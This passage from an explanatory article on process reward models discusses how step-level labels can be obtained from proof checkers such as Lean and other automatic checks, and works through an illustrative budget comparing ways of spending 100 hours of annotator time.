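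*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still describes getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human work as the central challenge for PRMs. This is hardest where there is no answer key and models share misconceptions, because rollouts and agreement between models are then both unreliable.

### When a program can check every step

In a formal proof, the model writes each step in a language that a proof checker such as Lean can read. The checker accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier results under fixed rules, so it can provide first-error labels with almost no human labour. If a check takes 1% as much work as writing a step and the model makes an error every 100 steps, the silent-error rule gives an inspection interval of √(100 × 0.01), or one step, so every step should be checked.

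People still have to confirm that the formal theorem states what they meant to prove, because a proof checker will also accept a valid proof of a weaker theorem or of one with a mistaken definition. To do this, they read the statement and its definitions, which may be a few lines even when the proof has thousands. A proof checker also doesn't show whether a valid step is useful, which Lightman and colleagues asked their annotators to judge.

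Most reasoning isn't formal, but programs can check parts of it. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes automatic labels from symbolic verification, consistency checks and the results of running code. These checks are less complete than a proof checker, since code can pass all its tests and still fail on an untested input.

### How far do 100 hours go?

The figures in this example are invented. A developer has 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes, of annotator time. Each chain has 20 steps, the model gets 5% of steps wrong, and any error leads to a wrong answer. Opening a problem takes 2 minutes. Reading a step takes 1 minute up to the first error and 2 minutes after it, because steps that build on wrong work are harder to judge.

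| What people label | Minutes per chain | Chains labelled | First errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 29.2 | 206 | 132 |
| Steps up to the first error | 14.8 | 405 | 260 |
| The outcome, without an answer key | 14.8 | 405 | None recorded |
| Steps up to the first error, only in chains that an answer key marks wrong | 10.8 | **554** | **554** |

Without an answer key, an annotator who marks a chain only as "wrong" does the same reading as one who marks the first error, but doesn't record where the error is.

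Labelling every step covers about half as many chains as stopping at the first error. It would record 206 errors, even counting those after the first in each chain, while stopping early would record 260. This result depends on steps after the first error taking longer to label. If they also took 1 minute each, labelling every step would cover 273 chains and record 273 errors, slightly more errors than stopping early.

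An answer key lets people skip sound chains, which more than doubles the number of errors they locate. Choosing chains with convincing wrong answers might help further. If these chains took 16 minutes each, people could label 375 of them. If the 2.6-fold gain from the simulation also applied to human labels, those 375 would be worth about 975 randomly chosen chains. In the same time, people could label 405 randomly chosen chains.

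For problems that have short answers but no answer key, the developer could also pay people to write the keys. If solving a problem takes 15 minutes, 100 hours of work produces keys for 400 problems. A program can then use the keys to give outcome labels to any number of chains on those problems, and the keys make Monte Carlo labels possible too. This example assumes that bad reasoning never leads to a right answer, but neither kind of label would reliably catch such cases if they occurred.
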